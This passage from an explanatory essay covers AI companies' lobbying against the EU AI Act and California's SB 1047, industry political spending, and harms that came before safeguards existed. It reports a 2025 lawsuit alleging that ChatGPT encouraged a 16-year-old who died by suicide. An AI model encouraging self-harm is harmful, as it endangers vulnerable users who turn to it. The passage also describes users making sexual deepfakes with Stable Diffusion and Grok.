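Releases also gave companies the money and influence to resist new rules. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act and had told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047. Altman had proposed licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he warned senators against requiring government approval before a release.

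By 2025 the industry's lobbying had become a large political operation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, started with more than $100 million from backers that included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Money from selling models thus paid for lobbying both for and against regulation. Supporters of gradual release had expected exposure to the models to give governments time to act, but companies also used that time to organise.

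Some people were harmed before any defence existed. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. Whatever a court decides about the cause of his death, OpenAI could have known before he died that teenagers used ChatGPT.

The gap was longer for sexual deepfakes, which people could make with Stable Diffusion from August 2022. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours. Grok's users produced their millions of sexualised images during that one-year period.
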